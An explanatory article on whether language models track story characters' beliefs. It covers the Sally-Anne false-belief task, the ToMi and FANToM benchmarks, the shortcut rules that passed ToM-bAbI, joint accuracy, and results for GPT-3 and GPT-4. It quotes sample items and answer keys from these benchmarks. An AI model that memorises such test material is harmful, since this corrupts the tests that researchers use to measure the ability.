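# Do language models track what story characters believe? The ToMi and FANToM tests and what their results show

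## The false-belief test and how it became a reading test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to others and to reason from them. Someone who sees a colleague search the wrong drawer for her keys, and explains it by her belief that the keys are there, is using theory of mind. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested young children for this ability by acting out scenes in which a character forms a belief that the child knows is false. In 2017 researchers began giving written versions of such scenes to question-answering programs. Researchers now use the same kind of test on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Two of these tests, ToMi and FANToM, follow the plan of an experiment with two dolls. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation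 of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, built ToMi from short generated stories about moved objects. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, built theirs from conversations that a participant partly missed.

### Sally, Anne and the marble

*Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted a puppet play that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had published two years earlier. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child knows which is which. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne hides the marble in her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child the belief question, “Where will Sally look for her marble?” The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble.

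The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If she had stayed and watched, she would look in the box, and a child could answer correctly by pointing to the marble, without considering what Sally believes. When her belief is false, a child who relies on their own knowledge will answer "the box", and one who considers Sally's belief will answer "the basket". A false-belief question is about a character whose belief differs from the facts of the story, and a true-belief question is about one whose belief matches them.

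The experimenter asks two control questions along with the belief question. The reality question is where the marble really is. A child who missed Anne's move still thinks the marble is in the basket and will point there when asked about Sally, which looks like success, but will get the reality question wrong. The memory question is where the marble was in the beginning. A child who has forgotten the basket cannot point to it when asked about Sally, even if the child understands that she can hold a false belief. Without the memory question, the experimenter would mistake forgetting for a failure to understand belief.

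Every child answered both control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of the 27 typically developing children (mean age about four and a half) passed, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome, but 16 of the 20 autistic children failed. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also ran the scene a second time with a new hiding place, the experimenter's pocket. The autistic children who failed again pointed to where the marble was, now the pocket, and never to the box, so their errors came from neither a habit of pointing to the box nor contrariness. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that these children did not appreciate the difference between their own knowledge and the doll's. They needed the control answers and the exact wrong answers, as well as the score, to support that conclusion, and researchers need the same evidence to draw conclusions about machines.

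### Beliefs about beliefs

Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about what another person believes. Perner and Wimmer tested children on second-order beliefs in 1985 with a story about an ice-cream van, which *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) retells. Mary and John meet an ice-cream man in the park, and he tells them he will be there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then decides to leave and tells John that he is going to the church. On the way he runs into Mary and tells her too, but John does not know this. The children had to say where John thinks Mary will go to get ice cream.

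The answer is the park. By this point John and Mary both know where the van is, and John's only mistake is about what Mary knows. The experimenters also asked whether Mary knows that the van is at the church, because a child who overlooked the meeting on the road would suppose that she believes it is in the park. That child would also answer "the park", but by reporting Mary's belief rather than John's belief about it. Perner and Wimmer found that children of six and seven could answer the second-order question. Children master first-order false-belief tasks at around four, according to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024).

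### From dolls to sentences

In *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) turned the doll scene into text. They borrowed the format of bAbI, a collection of toy reading exercises from Facebook in which a few plain sentences are followed by a question with a one-word answer. A program has a short list of people, objects, containers and verbs, and a template that fixes the order of the verbs. It can write thousands of stories by filling the template with different names. In a typical story, Sally places the milk in the pantry and leaves the kitchen, Anne moves the milk to the fridge, Sally returns, and the question is where Sally searched for the milk. The true-belief version is the same except that Sally never leaves, so the answer changes from the pantry to the fridge.

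Grant and colleagues tested a memory network, a neural network that stores each sentence of a story, weighs the stored sentences by their relevance to the question and produces an answer from the weighted mixture. It solved most of the bAbI exercises, but its results on the belief stories depended heavily on what it had trained on. In one condition, they trained it on stories that state Sally's belief outright and tested it on stories that leave the belief unstated. The network passed the false-belief test, which alone would have suggested that it understood Sally's belief, but it failed the true-belief test. It seems to have learned to find the sentence that mentions Sally together with a container, and to answer with that container. In both stories this gives the pantry, where she put the milk. That answer is right in the false-belief story but wrong in the true-belief story, where Sally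 has just watched Anne carry the milk to the fridge.

When the network was trained on stories of exactly the same form as the test, half with true beliefs and half with false ones, its median score was only about 55% on each kind, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two containers. The researchers then gave the network a separate memory for each character, holding only the sentences which that character had observed. The network became nearly perfect when its training stories were the most varied. But the researchers had marked who observed what, and they acknowledge that a reader normally has to infer that from the story.

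The written version also dropped some of the original's safeguards. Each story came with a single question, so a correct answer about Sally's belief didn't show that the network could also give the milk's real location. Nematzadeh and colleagues criticised this, restored the memory and reality questions and added second-order ones, in stories that later authors called ToM-bAbI. Le and colleagues argued more strongly that a correct answer to a false-belief question is meaningful only if the answer to the reality question is also correct.

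The move to text also means that the program receives every sentence, including the ones about what happened behind Sally's back, so Kim and colleagues call a model in this position an omniscient observer. To answer for Sally, it has to set aside the sentence about Anne and the fridge, even though that sentence gives the latest and most accurate information about the milk. Adults can find this difficult too. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* (Foulds, Khudiakova and Surtees, 2026) used a task in which Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container and goes out to play, and her sister moves it to a red one and rearranges the containers. Participants state, as percentages, how likely Vicki is to look first in each container. When Susan Birch and Paul Bloom ran this task in 2007, adults who knew where the violin really was overestimated the chance that Vicki would look there,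 an effect the two psychologists called a curse of knowledge. A model that answers for a character using information the character lacks is therefore making a mistake that people also make, though usually to a lesser degree.

### What a valid test requires

Psychologists have also questioned what such tests measure. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tests and concluded that a participant can pass most of them without representing another person's mental state. They proposed two conditions for a valid test.

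One criterion, called non-merging, requires the other person's mental state to differ from the respondent's own, so that the respondent has to keep the two apart. Kim and colleagues give an example that violates it. Two people both believe that the TV remote is on the sofa, and someone asks one of them where the other thinks it is. "On the sofa" is correct, but the respondent could have based that answer on either person's belief.

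The other condition, mentalizing, is that no simpler process can explain success. A task that asks people to recognise that a laughing person is happy fails this condition, because they can succeed by matching a sound or a face to a word for an emotion. The widely used Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test has the same weakness. Participants look at photographs of the eye area and choose one of four words for what the person is thinking or feeling. Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024) judged that the test meets neither condition. It appears in 41 of the 90 studies they reviewed in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*.

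The word "mentalizing" can be confusing because many psychologists use it for the ability itself. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024), a panel of experts recommended using it this way and keeping "theory of mind" for the everyday knowledge about minds that people draw on. The ToMi and FANToM papers use "theory of mind" for the ability.

False-belief tasks satisfy both conditions in Quesque and Rossetti's analysis. It is less clear whether people's scores group as the analysis predicts. Montgomery and colleagues gave 207 adults a set of theory-of-mind tests. The strongest link was between two tests that meet the conditions, a false-belief test and one about non-literal remarks such as irony. But a test with moving geometric shapes, which the analysis excludes, also grouped with them.

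Applying non-merging to a language model takes an extra step, because it is not obvious that a model has a mental state of its own to keep apart from the character's. Kim and colleagues use the text in place of that mental state, since the model has the whole conversation and the character has only part of it. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that giving a model the entire conversation often removes the distinction the condition requires. Kim and colleagues seem to be right about false-belief questions, because a model that merely reports what it has read will get them wrong. The objection holds for true-belief questions, since the reader's knowledge and the character's belief lead to the same answer. A test still needs true-belief questions, because true-belief stories exposed the rule in Grant and colleagues' network.

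### Shortcuts, and some terms for language models

That rule is a shortcut, a way to get right answers from surface patterns without working out who knows what. Le and colleagues compare the problem to Clever Hans, a horse famous for arithmetic that actually got its answers by reading the reactions of the people around it. Counting the horse's correct answers would not have revealed how it reached them. An examiner has to test it without the cue, for instance by having someone who does not know the answer ask the question.

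Generated stories are especially open to shortcuts. A program that writes thousands of them from a few templates repeats every accidental pattern in those templates, and a network can answer correctly by learning just one that matches the answers. The line between using a shortcut and tracking beliefs is not perfectly sharp, though. A short rule that checks whether Sally was in the kitchen when the milk moved does keep track of who saw what. If that rule counts as a shortcut, little is left that could count as theory of mind, at least in stories this simple.

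How a model arrives at its answer also depends on how developers trained it and how testers used it. Prompting means giving a trained model its task as text, sometimes with a few worked examples, without changing the model. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of a particular task, which adjusts the numbers inside it that determine its output. Fine-tuning on ten thousand stories about milk and pantries gives a model ample opportunity to learn their patterns, which a prompted model lacks unless its training text already contained the Sally and Anne story. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A reasoning model is trained to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs.

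A right or wrong answer on such a test does not by itself show whether a language model tracks what a character believes. If the model reads about the milk and answers that Sally will look in the pantry, it may have worked out what she saw and therefore what she believes, or it may have matched a pattern. If it answers "the fridge", it may not understand that beliefs can be false, or it may have overlooked the sentence in which she left the room.

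## ToMi: generated stories about moved objects

ToMi is a corrected version of ToM-bAbI, an earlier test by Nematzadeh and colleagues. Le and colleagues found that a short program could score 100% on ToM-bAbI without reading any of the characters' names, so they designed ToMi to prevent that program and others like it from scoring well.

### How a few rules solved ToM-bAbI

Nematzadeh and colleagues generated the ToM-bAbI stories from three fixed templates. In each, two people, say Isla and Benjamin, enter a bathroom where a cabbage is in a green pantry, and Isla moves the cabbage to a red drawer. In the true-belief template, Benjamin stays and watches. In the false-belief template, he leaves before the move. The second-order false-belief template starts like the false-belief one, but Isla also leaves after moving the cabbage, and then Benjamin comes back. The stories assume that anyone who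 enters a room sees where the object is, so Benjamin knows about the drawer, but Isla doesn't know that he knows. The same assumption also matters for ToMi's answer key.

Each story comes with one of four questions, and the right answer depends on the template:

| Question | Benjamin stays | Benjamin leaves before the move | Benjamin leaves, then returns after Isla has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the cabbage at the beginning? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
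| Reality: where is the cabbage really? | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| First-order: where will Benjamin look for it? | drawer | pantry | drawer |
| Second-order: where does Isla think Benjamin searches for it? | drawer | pantry | pantry |

Le and colleagues noticed that the templates leave traces in the wording. A true-belief story never contains the word "exited". A false-belief story contains it once, before the move, and a second-order false-belief story contains it again after the move. The rules they wrote use only such words and the order of the sentences:

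- If the question contains "beginning", give the container in the first sentence that mentions the cabbage.
- If it contains "really", give the container in the last sentence that mentions the cabbage.
- If it contains "look", find the last "exited" in the story and give the container named most recently before it.
- If it contains "think", do the same with the first "exited".

When nobody exits, the rules for "look" and "think" both give the cabbage's last container.

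Suppose Benjamin leaves, Isla moves the cabbage to the drawer and leaves, and Benjamin returns. The question is where he will look for the cabbage. The last "exited" is in the sentence about Isla, and the container named most recently before it is the drawer, so the rule gives the right answer. But Benjamin will look in the drawer because he saw the cabbage there when he came back, not because Isla left. The rule works only because the template always makes Isla leave between the move and his return.

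As a precaution, Nematzadeh and colleagues had inserted an irrelevant sentence about a ringing phone at random places. This defeats a rule that always gives the container in the fourth line, but not rules that search for particular words. They had also made a harder version, in which each test story combines four such episodes, with one question at the end. The rules scored 100% on that version as well.

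Wrong answers on ToM-bAbI were hard to interpret too. Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four networks, and none succeeded on the harder version. The researchers concluded that the networks could not keep track of inconsistent states of the world, such as where an object is and where someone believes it to be. But some of their results suggest a simpler problem. When they cut the memory network's capacity from 50 sentences to 10, its accuracy on first-order questions in false-belief stories rose from 5.1% to 97.5%. With room for at most two episodes, the network had fewer irrelevant objects and containers to confuse with the ones in the question. Le and colleagues later trained the same kind of network and got 98.6% on first-order questions and 95.3% on second-order ones. It did worst on memory questions, with 71.9%, because the answer could be further back in the story than its memory reached.

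### One generator for every kind of story

Le and colleagues used "reasoning about another agent" as their working definition of theory of mind. They argued that solving a test of it should at least require some information about the other agent. Their main change was to replace the three templates with a single random generator.

Le and colleagues describe the procedure in a supplement to their paper. The program picks two rooms, an object, two containers and two characters. One character plays Anne, who moves the object, and the other plays Sally, who comes and goes. Both enter the same room, in random order, and a sentence identifies the container holding the object.

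The program chooses what happens next at random. In the shorter continuation, it shuffles two actions, Anne moving the object and Sally leaving, so Sally's belief is true if she sees the move and false if she leaves first. In the longer continuation, it shuffles the move with two changes of room by Sally. She may leave and return before the move, return only after it, or go to the other room and stay there. If the sequence ends with Sally returning or entering the other room, Anne may also leave just before that. Sally leaves at some point in every sequence, so the word "exited" no longer separates false beliefs from true ones.

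The program records each character's beliefs as it writes, and uses the record to classify the finished story as true-belief, false-belief or second-order false-belief. It gets equal numbers of each type by rejection sampling, which means it keeps generating stories and discards any whose type has already reached its quota. ToM-bAbI also had equal numbers, but its stories of each type came from a separate template, which the rules could detect.

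The program then adds distractors. A third character may enter one of the two rooms, and may leave again. In up to two more sentences, somebody likes, loves, dislikes or hates an object or container. The third character's exits are particularly useful because they add sentences with "exited" that are irrelevant to the question. The sentences about likes and dislikes mention objects and containers that play no part in the answer, so counting how often a word appears helps a network less.

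ToMi also has six questions for every story, where ToM-bAbI had one: a reality question, a memory question, a first-order question about each of the two main characters, and two second-order questions, one about what each character thinks the other believes. ToM-bAbI's first-order question was always about the character in Benjamin's position. *Beyond Belief Nesting*, by You, Wang and colleagues (2026), counts 5,994 questions in the released test set, which works out to 999 stories.

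### Carter, Abigail and the potato

In one example story from the ToMi paper, Oliver dislikes the kitchen. Carter and Abigail enter a porch, where a potato is in a green suitcase. Abigail leaves the porch and enters the hall. Carter then moves the potato to a green envelope. Finally, Oliver enters the hall.

Oliver is the distractor, and his tastes and movements don't affect any answer. Carter plays Anne's part and Abigail plays Sally's. The six questions are below, with their answers and the answers the old rules would give.

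| Question | Right answer | Old rules |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the potato in the beginning? | suitcase | suitcase |
| Where is the potato really? | envelope | envelope |
| Where will Carter look for the potato? | envelope | suitcase |
| Where will Abigail look for the potato? | suitcase | suitcase |
| Where does Carter think Abigail will look? | suitcase | suitcase |
| Where does Abigail think Carter will look? | suitcase | suitcase |

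Carter moved the potato, so he will look in the envelope. Abigail left before the move, so she will look in the suitcase. Carter saw her leave, so he expects her to look in the suitcase. Abigail has no reason to think that Carter has moved anything, so she wrongly expects him to look in the suitcase too.

The old rule for "look" finds the last "exited", which is Abigail's, and gives the container named most recently before it, the suitcase. It gives the same answer for Carter because it doesn't use the name in the question. The two questions differ only in the name but have different answers, so no rule that doesn't use the name can answer both correctly.

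A rule that uses the names can succeed by finding when the named character was on the porch and giving the last container that held the potato during that time. Its answer is the envelope for Carter and the suitcase for Abigail. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate set of rules could solve ToMi, but it would have to take the characters into account. One such method, SymbolicToM, builds graphs of what each character believes as the story proceeds, relying on the fixed actions and sentence forms of ToMi stories. With the language model GPT-4o supplying the answers, it reached 98.6% in tests reported by *AutoToM* (2025), though it is hard to apply to stories written in any other way. ToMi therefore rules out shortcuts that ignore the characters, but not a procedure that tracks who is in which room and works only on sentences of this kind.

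The second-order questions are also easier than they seem. To say where Carter thinks Abigail believes the potato is, a reader has to keep track of both where Carter put it, in the envelope, and where he and Abigail last saw it together, in the suitcase. But a reader can say where Abigail thinks Carter believes it is just by reporting Abigail's own belief, because she last knew it to be in the suitcase, with Carter beside her.

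You et al. checked all 1,998 second-order questions in ToMi's test set for this difference, using a record of the events in each story rather than the answer key. Only 36.2% depend on two distinct events. In the others, the outer character's own belief is also the correct answer. Sometimes this is because both characters witnessed the decisive event. More often they witnessed different things, but nothing happened to the object in the meantime. A model could therefore do fairly well on ToMi's second-order questions without representing a belief about a belief.

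### Joint accuracy

The old rules get five of the six potato questions right, or 83%. An ordinary average would give them credit for that, although they have failed to distinguish Carter from Abigail. Le and colleagues therefore also report joint accuracy, which counts a story as correct only if all six answers are correct:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_J(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\ \prod_{q\in Q_s}\mathbf{1}(\hat a_q=a_q)$$

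Here $S$ is the set of stories, $Q_s$ is the set of questions about story $s$, $a_q$ is the correct answer to question $q$, and $\hat a_q$ is the model's answer. The term $\mathbf{1}(\hat a_q=a_q)$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, so the product of a story's six terms is 1 only when every answer is right. The formula averages these products over the stories. The old rules score 0 on the potato story.

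Joint accuracy uses the control questions the same way the doll experiment does. When each question comes with a different story, as in ToM-bAbI, a model can do better on belief questions by doing worse on reality questions without anyone noticing.

Joint accuracy can be much lower than average accuracy, and the size of the gap shows how much errors cluster in certain stories. EntNet, the best network in the 2019 experiments, answered 90.6% of ToMi questions correctly. If each answer had an independent 90.6% chance of being right, the chance of getting all six questions about a story right would be 0.906 to the sixth power, or about 55%. Unequal chances with the same average would make it lower. EntNet's joint accuracy was 66.8%, so its errors must cluster. In 100 stories (600 questions), it would make about 56 errors, all in about 33 stories, or 1.7 errors per failed story.

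The way the stories work should produce some clustering. If both characters see the move, the answer to every belief question is the object's real location. In the potato story, three of the four belief questions have a different answer, so a network that tends to report the real location is likely to get all three wrong.

### What the 2019 networks got wrong

Le and colleagues trained three kinds of network on ToMi stories, all of which had done well on the original bAbI exercises. The memory network (MemNN) is the kind Grant and colleagues had tested. The relation network (RelNet) processes the sentences in pairs, each pair together with the question. The recurrent entity network (EntNet) reads the story in order and updates a set of memory slots as it goes, so it can learn to follow particular people and objects. None of the three was a language model in today's sense, and all were trained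 only on the generated stories.

| Accuracy on ToMi (%) | Old rules | MemNN | RelNet | EntNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all questions | 77.5 | 77.2 | 86.0 | 90.6 |
| Joint accuracy | 36.5 | 44.3 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| First-order, no false belief | not reported | 85.5 | 96.4 | 94.3 |
| First-order, false belief | not reported | 12.6 | 10.4 | 55.0 |
| Second-order, no false belief | not reported | 82.7 | 95.4 | 85.1 |
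| Second-order, false belief | not reported | 17.3 | 17.8 | 36.6 |

The rules that had been perfect on ToM-bAbI fell to 77.5% on average and 36.5% jointly. They still complete a good number of stories because they answer all six questions correctly whenever the object moves before the only exit. Their score is a useful baseline because a program can reach it on ToMi while ignoring the characters. The memory network did no better on average.

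The averages look respectable mainly because few of the questions involve a false belief. The memory network's scores imply that about a fifth of the first-order questions and just over a quarter of the second-order ones do. Even in a story where Sally misses the move, the first-order question about Anne is a true-belief question, and the reality and memory questions never depend on beliefs. A network could get every false-belief question wrong and everything else right, and its average would still be about 84%. (On the same proportions, EntNet's scores by question type average only about 86%, not 90.6%, so the two sets of figures may come from different training runs. Its errors cluster on either figure.)

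Guessing between the story's two containers would give about 50% accuracy on false-belief questions. The memory network scored 12.6% and the relation network 10.4%, so they were not simply guessing. The relation network answered every reality question correctly but was nearly always wrong when a character's belief differed from reality, as one would expect if it mostly reported where the object was. The autistic children who failed the doll test made the same error, but the cause may be different. If the real location is usually the right answer in the training set, a network can answer most of the training questions correctly by always giving that location.

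Comparing the two first-order rows shows whether a network was sensitive to a character's belief at all. When the belief was true, the memory network answered wrongly 14.5% of the time. If those wrong answers named the story's other container, it chose the old container about as often when the character had seen the move as when the character had missed it. On the same assumption, EntNet chose the old container 5.7% of the time when the character had seen the move and 55.0% of the time when the character had missed it. EntNet was therefore strongly sensitive to the difference, even though it got nearly half of the false-belief questions wrong. Labelling errors in the released questions make these comparisons somewhat less reliable, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

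Le and colleagues attributed EntNet's advantage to its design, which explicitly tracks the state of the world. They thought a model that solved ToMi would show some ability to reason about first- and second-order false beliefs, but they called success on it only a prerequisite for a full theory of mind because the stories use such simple language. A reader of real text must also work out whom a pronoun refers to, interpret ambiguous words and use common sense, and ToMi requires hardly any of this.

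### GPT-3 and the most recent container

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), Sap, Le Bras and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, on ToMi. GPT-3 had learned from web text and had no special training on stories about moved objects. Its task was in one respect easier than that of the 2019 networks, because every question came with two candidate answers, the object's original container and its final one. Sap and colleagues counted whichever one GPT-3 rated as the more probable continuation as its answer, so it could not write out any reasoning first.

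They generated new stories with Le and colleagues' code and removed the questions whose answer keys they found to be wrong. From the rest they drew 519 fact questions (ToMi's memory and reality questions), 778 true-belief questions and 564 false-belief questions, for a total of 1,861. The belief questions included first- and second-order questions. Because the sample consists of separate questions rather than whole stories, the results are ordinary accuracies and lack the safeguard of joint accuracy.

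Each prompt could contain up to 24 worked examples of the same type as the question. For belief questions, half the examples involved true beliefs and half involved false ones. With examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model answered 90 to 100% of the fact questions correctly, so it could evidently follow what happened to the object. On belief questions it got only 55 to 60% right, and the smaller models did not get above 55%. Using more than four examples did not improve results substantially.

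GPT-3's best score, 60%, overstates how well it tracked beliefs. Of the 1,342 belief questions, 778 concern true beliefs, so a program that always names the object's latest container would get 58% right.

GPT-3 was probably doing partly the same thing, judging by its separate scores for true and false beliefs. As the number of examples grew, its accuracy on true-belief questions rose, peaked at four examples and then fell, while its accuracy on false-belief questions did roughly the reverse. Sap and colleagues traced this to how often GPT-3 chose the object's latest container, which is right for true beliefs and wrong for false ones. In one of their stories, James leaves the playroom while some beans are in a treasure chest, and Jackson then moves them to the pantry. When asked where James will look for the beans, GPT-3 chose the pantry. With more than eight examples, it was about equally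 poor on both kinds of question. The examples changed how strongly it favoured one container but did not teach it to pick the right one for the character.

Researchers had already described this preference for recently mentioned items, known as recency bias, in other uses of language models. It is another possible explanation for GPT-3's errors, besides a failure to understand that beliefs can be false. A model that favours the last container mentioned will answer "the pantry" for James regardless of what it can infer about him. GPT-3's high scores on fact questions do not show which explanation is right, because apart from memory questions, these seldom required it to name an earlier container. On memory questions, it learned from the examples to give the original container. So it could override the bias when the question named the earlier time, but not reliably when the answer depended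 on what a character had missed.

Sap and colleagues worried more about the opposite mistake, in which a model does well for the wrong reason. They noted that a model given many ToMi examples might in theory reverse-engineer the story generator, which is a greater risk for models fine-tuned on ToMi. For GPT-3, this possibility only strengthened their conclusion, because the model did badly despite any patterns it could have used.

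In March 2023, Sap and colleagues added results for newer OpenAI models on a random sample of 400 questions, this time without examples. These models had been further trained to follow instructions, and most had also been trained to produce answers that people preferred. The models did better on fact questions, but on belief questions the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo got 60% and GPT-4 got 59%. The researchers concluded that the newer models were still far from human ability.

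Scores on plain ToMi have risen a good deal since then. *AutoToM* reports that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, got 77.0% of 1,000 questions with corrected labels right, including 80.3% of first-order and 62.3% of second-order questions. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (April 2026) cites near-perfect results on several of the older, template-based tests from models that simply wrote out a chain of thought.

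## FANToM: conversations that someone missed

Kim and colleagues built FANToM to test whether a model can work out who knows what from ordinary conversation instead of from a narrator's short, regular sentences. In FANToM, people chat about pets, travel or saving for retirement. Somebody leaves for a few minutes, the others keep talking, and most of the questions are about what that person missed.

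### Why conversations

A narrator chooses what to mention, and that choice can reveal the answer. Kim and colleagues give the example of a story in which an apple is moved and the narrator adds that Carlos did not see this, so he does not know where the apple is. A model asked about Carlos only has to repeat the sentence. ToMi has no sentences like that, but its stories are so short that a reader can guess a character's exit matters because it is mentioned. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the same problem with written versions of the doll experiment. A child who watches the dolls has to pick out what matters, but in a written description everything seems at least somewhat relevant.

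People in conversation rarely say what the others know, so a reader has to notice when someone leaves to get coffee, what the others say in the meantime, and whether anyone repeats it later.

The other reason for the change was that the classic tests had become too familiar. Kim (2023), FANToM's first author, points out in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?* that the Sally and Anne story is probably in models' training text. Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) later found some support for this worry in *XToM*. Before translating samples of ToMi and FANToM into four languages, they checked whether language models could reproduce the original items. Some outputs matched ToMi's story patterns or whole items, but none matched FANToM.

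A language model wrote FANToM's conversations. Kim and colleagues instructed it to make every departure and return explicit, so the characters say things like "I'll go grab a coffee" and "I'm back". The text contains clear signals about who is present, but no narrator explains what follows from them.

### How the conversations and questions were made

Kim and colleagues found that language models struggled to write theory-of-mind questions and answers for a conversation in a single step, so they divided the work into smaller steps.

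Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family trained to follow instructions, wrote the conversations. A program gave it a topic, such as pets, and a shuffled list of subtopics, such as breeds and special moves. The prompt introduced two or three people who had just met at a social event. At each new subtopic, the program picked someone to leave or join, with up to five people in the conversation at a time. It took the reason for leaving from a list of 64, including an expiring parking meter and a pet that needs attention. When somebody came back, the prompt included an instruction to signal the return without mentioning details of the earlier conversation.

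It matters that the characters are strangers, because if Kailey and Linda were old friends, Kailey might already know about Linda's dog even if she missed the conversation.

GPT-4 then summarized the information that the others had shared before the absent person arrived and had not mentioned since. It was given the conversation from before and after the arrival, with a line inserted to mark that moment. It then used the summary to write three factual questions that could not be answered with yes or no.

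GPT-4 wrote two answers to each factual question. It based the full answer on the part of the conversation that the person had missed, and the limited answer only on the part in which the person had participated. If that part contained nothing relevant, GPT-4 wrote that there was no information. It then turned the question into one about a character's belief, and the answers into two things the character might believe.

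When GPT-4 wrote most of the answer key, it didn't have to work out what the absent person knew while looking at the whole conversation, because the program had already removed what that person missed. A model taking the test doesn't get this help, which is how GPT-4 could do badly on the same test.

Crowdworkers read every conversation for coherence and checked the answers to the belief questions. Kim and colleagues removed the question sets that the workers marked as wrong, roughly 8.6% of the total, but some doubtful answers remain. The finished test has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions.

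### Kailey and the golden retriever

In the paper's main example, Kailey leaves a conversation with Linda, David and Sally to get a coffee. While she is away, the others talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey comes back and asks what they are discussing, but nobody tells her the breed.

The factual question is what breed Linda's dog is. The full answer is that Linda has a golden retriever, and the limited answer is that there is no information on the breed. The six question types come from this material:

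| Question type | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free response | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Kailey does not know the breed |
| Belief, choice | The same question with two options: she believes it is a golden retriever, or she does not know | Kailey does not know the breed |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? | Linda, David, Sally |
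| Answerability, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? (and so on for each person) | Yes for Linda, David and Sally, no for Kailey |
| Information access, list | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access, yes or no | Does Sally know this? (and so on for each person) | Yes for Linda, David and Sally, no for Kailey |

The answerability questions include the factual question but not its answer, so a model has to find the breed and then identify who heard it. The information-access questions state the breed, so the model only has to identify who heard it.

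Strictly speaking, Kailey has no belief about the dog's breed, true or false, whereas Sally in the doll experiment is wrongly sure that the marble is in the basket. The belief question may be slightly misleading, since asking what breed Kailey would think the dog is suggests that she has an opinion.

Other question sets come closer to the classic case. In one, while Gina is away, Anna tells Sabrina that she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna says that upbeat songs get her going when she exercises. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with the songs, which differs from the others' answer because Gina missed the earlier exchange.

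A model also cannot succeed by assuming that everyone who leaves is uninformed. In a conversation about retirement, Hazel tells Zachary and Cory that she contributes to a retirement account and invests in index funds. She then leaves to look after her pet, and later Alec comes back. Of the four, only Alec does not know about Hazel's investments, even though he is present and she has left.

One simple rule does fit all three examples. Whoever took part before somebody said "I'm back" knows the fact, and the person who said it does not. The way FANToM was built makes this pattern likely, because the tested information always comes from just before somebody joins. As with ToMi, it is debatable whether the rule is a shortcut, since it takes account of who was present. The rule fails if somebody tells the returning person the fact.

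In FANToM, the others may tell a returning person what they were talking about, as Cory does when he mentions retirement planning to Alec, but they do not repeat the tested fact. Davinci-003 was instructed not to repeat earlier details, and GPT-4 selected only information that did not come up again. If Linda had said after Kailey's return that her golden retriever hates the rain, Kailey would have learned the breed and the right answers would change. FANToM's questions about missed information never include such a case, so a model that treated everyone who had missed a fact as permanently unaware of it would make no mistakes on them. The questions test whether a model can identify what someone missed while absent and, with someone like Gina, what that person would conclude from what they heard afterwards, but not whether it can recognise when another speaker later supplies the missing fact.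 In ToMi, by contrast, some characters find out where an object is by walking back into the room.

### Tempting wrong answers

Kim and colleagues tried to meet Quesque and Rossetti's condition that no simpler process should explain success by making the wrong belief answer share more words with the conversation than the right one does. The conversation contains the words "golden retriever", and nobody in it says that Kailey does not know the breed. The belief question also repeats most of the words of the factual question. A model that repeats what the passage most similar to the question contains will therefore answer that Kailey believes the dog is a golden retriever.

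However, the design rewards the opposite habit, since a model that always answered "she does not know" would do well on questions like Kailey's. The questions about who does know partly catch this habit. Kim and colleagues also provide a control task in their code repository, with conversations in which nobody has missed the information, and ask anyone testing a new method to make sure that its scores on this task do not drop.

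Marking the free responses required a further program, SentenceBERT, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers such that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A response $r$ about Kailey counts as correct if

$$\cos\big(e(r),\,e(b_{\text{Kailey}})\big) > \cos\big(e(r),\,e(b_{\text{all}})\big)$$

where $e$ gives the list of numbers for a sentence, $b_{\text{Kailey}}$ is the answer based on what Kailey heard, $b_{\text{all}}$ is the answer based on the whole conversation, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are.

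A nonsensical response can pass this test, because one that only repeats the characters' names may happen to be closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. Kim and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score for word overlap, which combines the proportion of the response's words found in the right answer with the proportion of the right answer's words found in the response. Falcon Instruct 40B, an open model, scored 72.1% on the similarity test when writing out a chain of thought, more than GPT-4 or any other model, but its F1 score was only 18.4, against 44.0 for GPT-4.

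### One wrong answer fails the set

FANToM's strict measure, the All score, works like ToMi's joint accuracy. A model gets credit for a piece of information only if it correctly answers every type of question about that information. The All score excludes the free-response belief question because the human participants did not answer it, but a stricter version of the score includes it.

For Kailey's conversation, the All score requires at least eleven correct answers: one choice between beliefs, two lists, and two yes-or-no answers for each of four people. A model that gets one yes-or-no question about Sally wrong receives the same All score for this conversation as a model that gets everything wrong.

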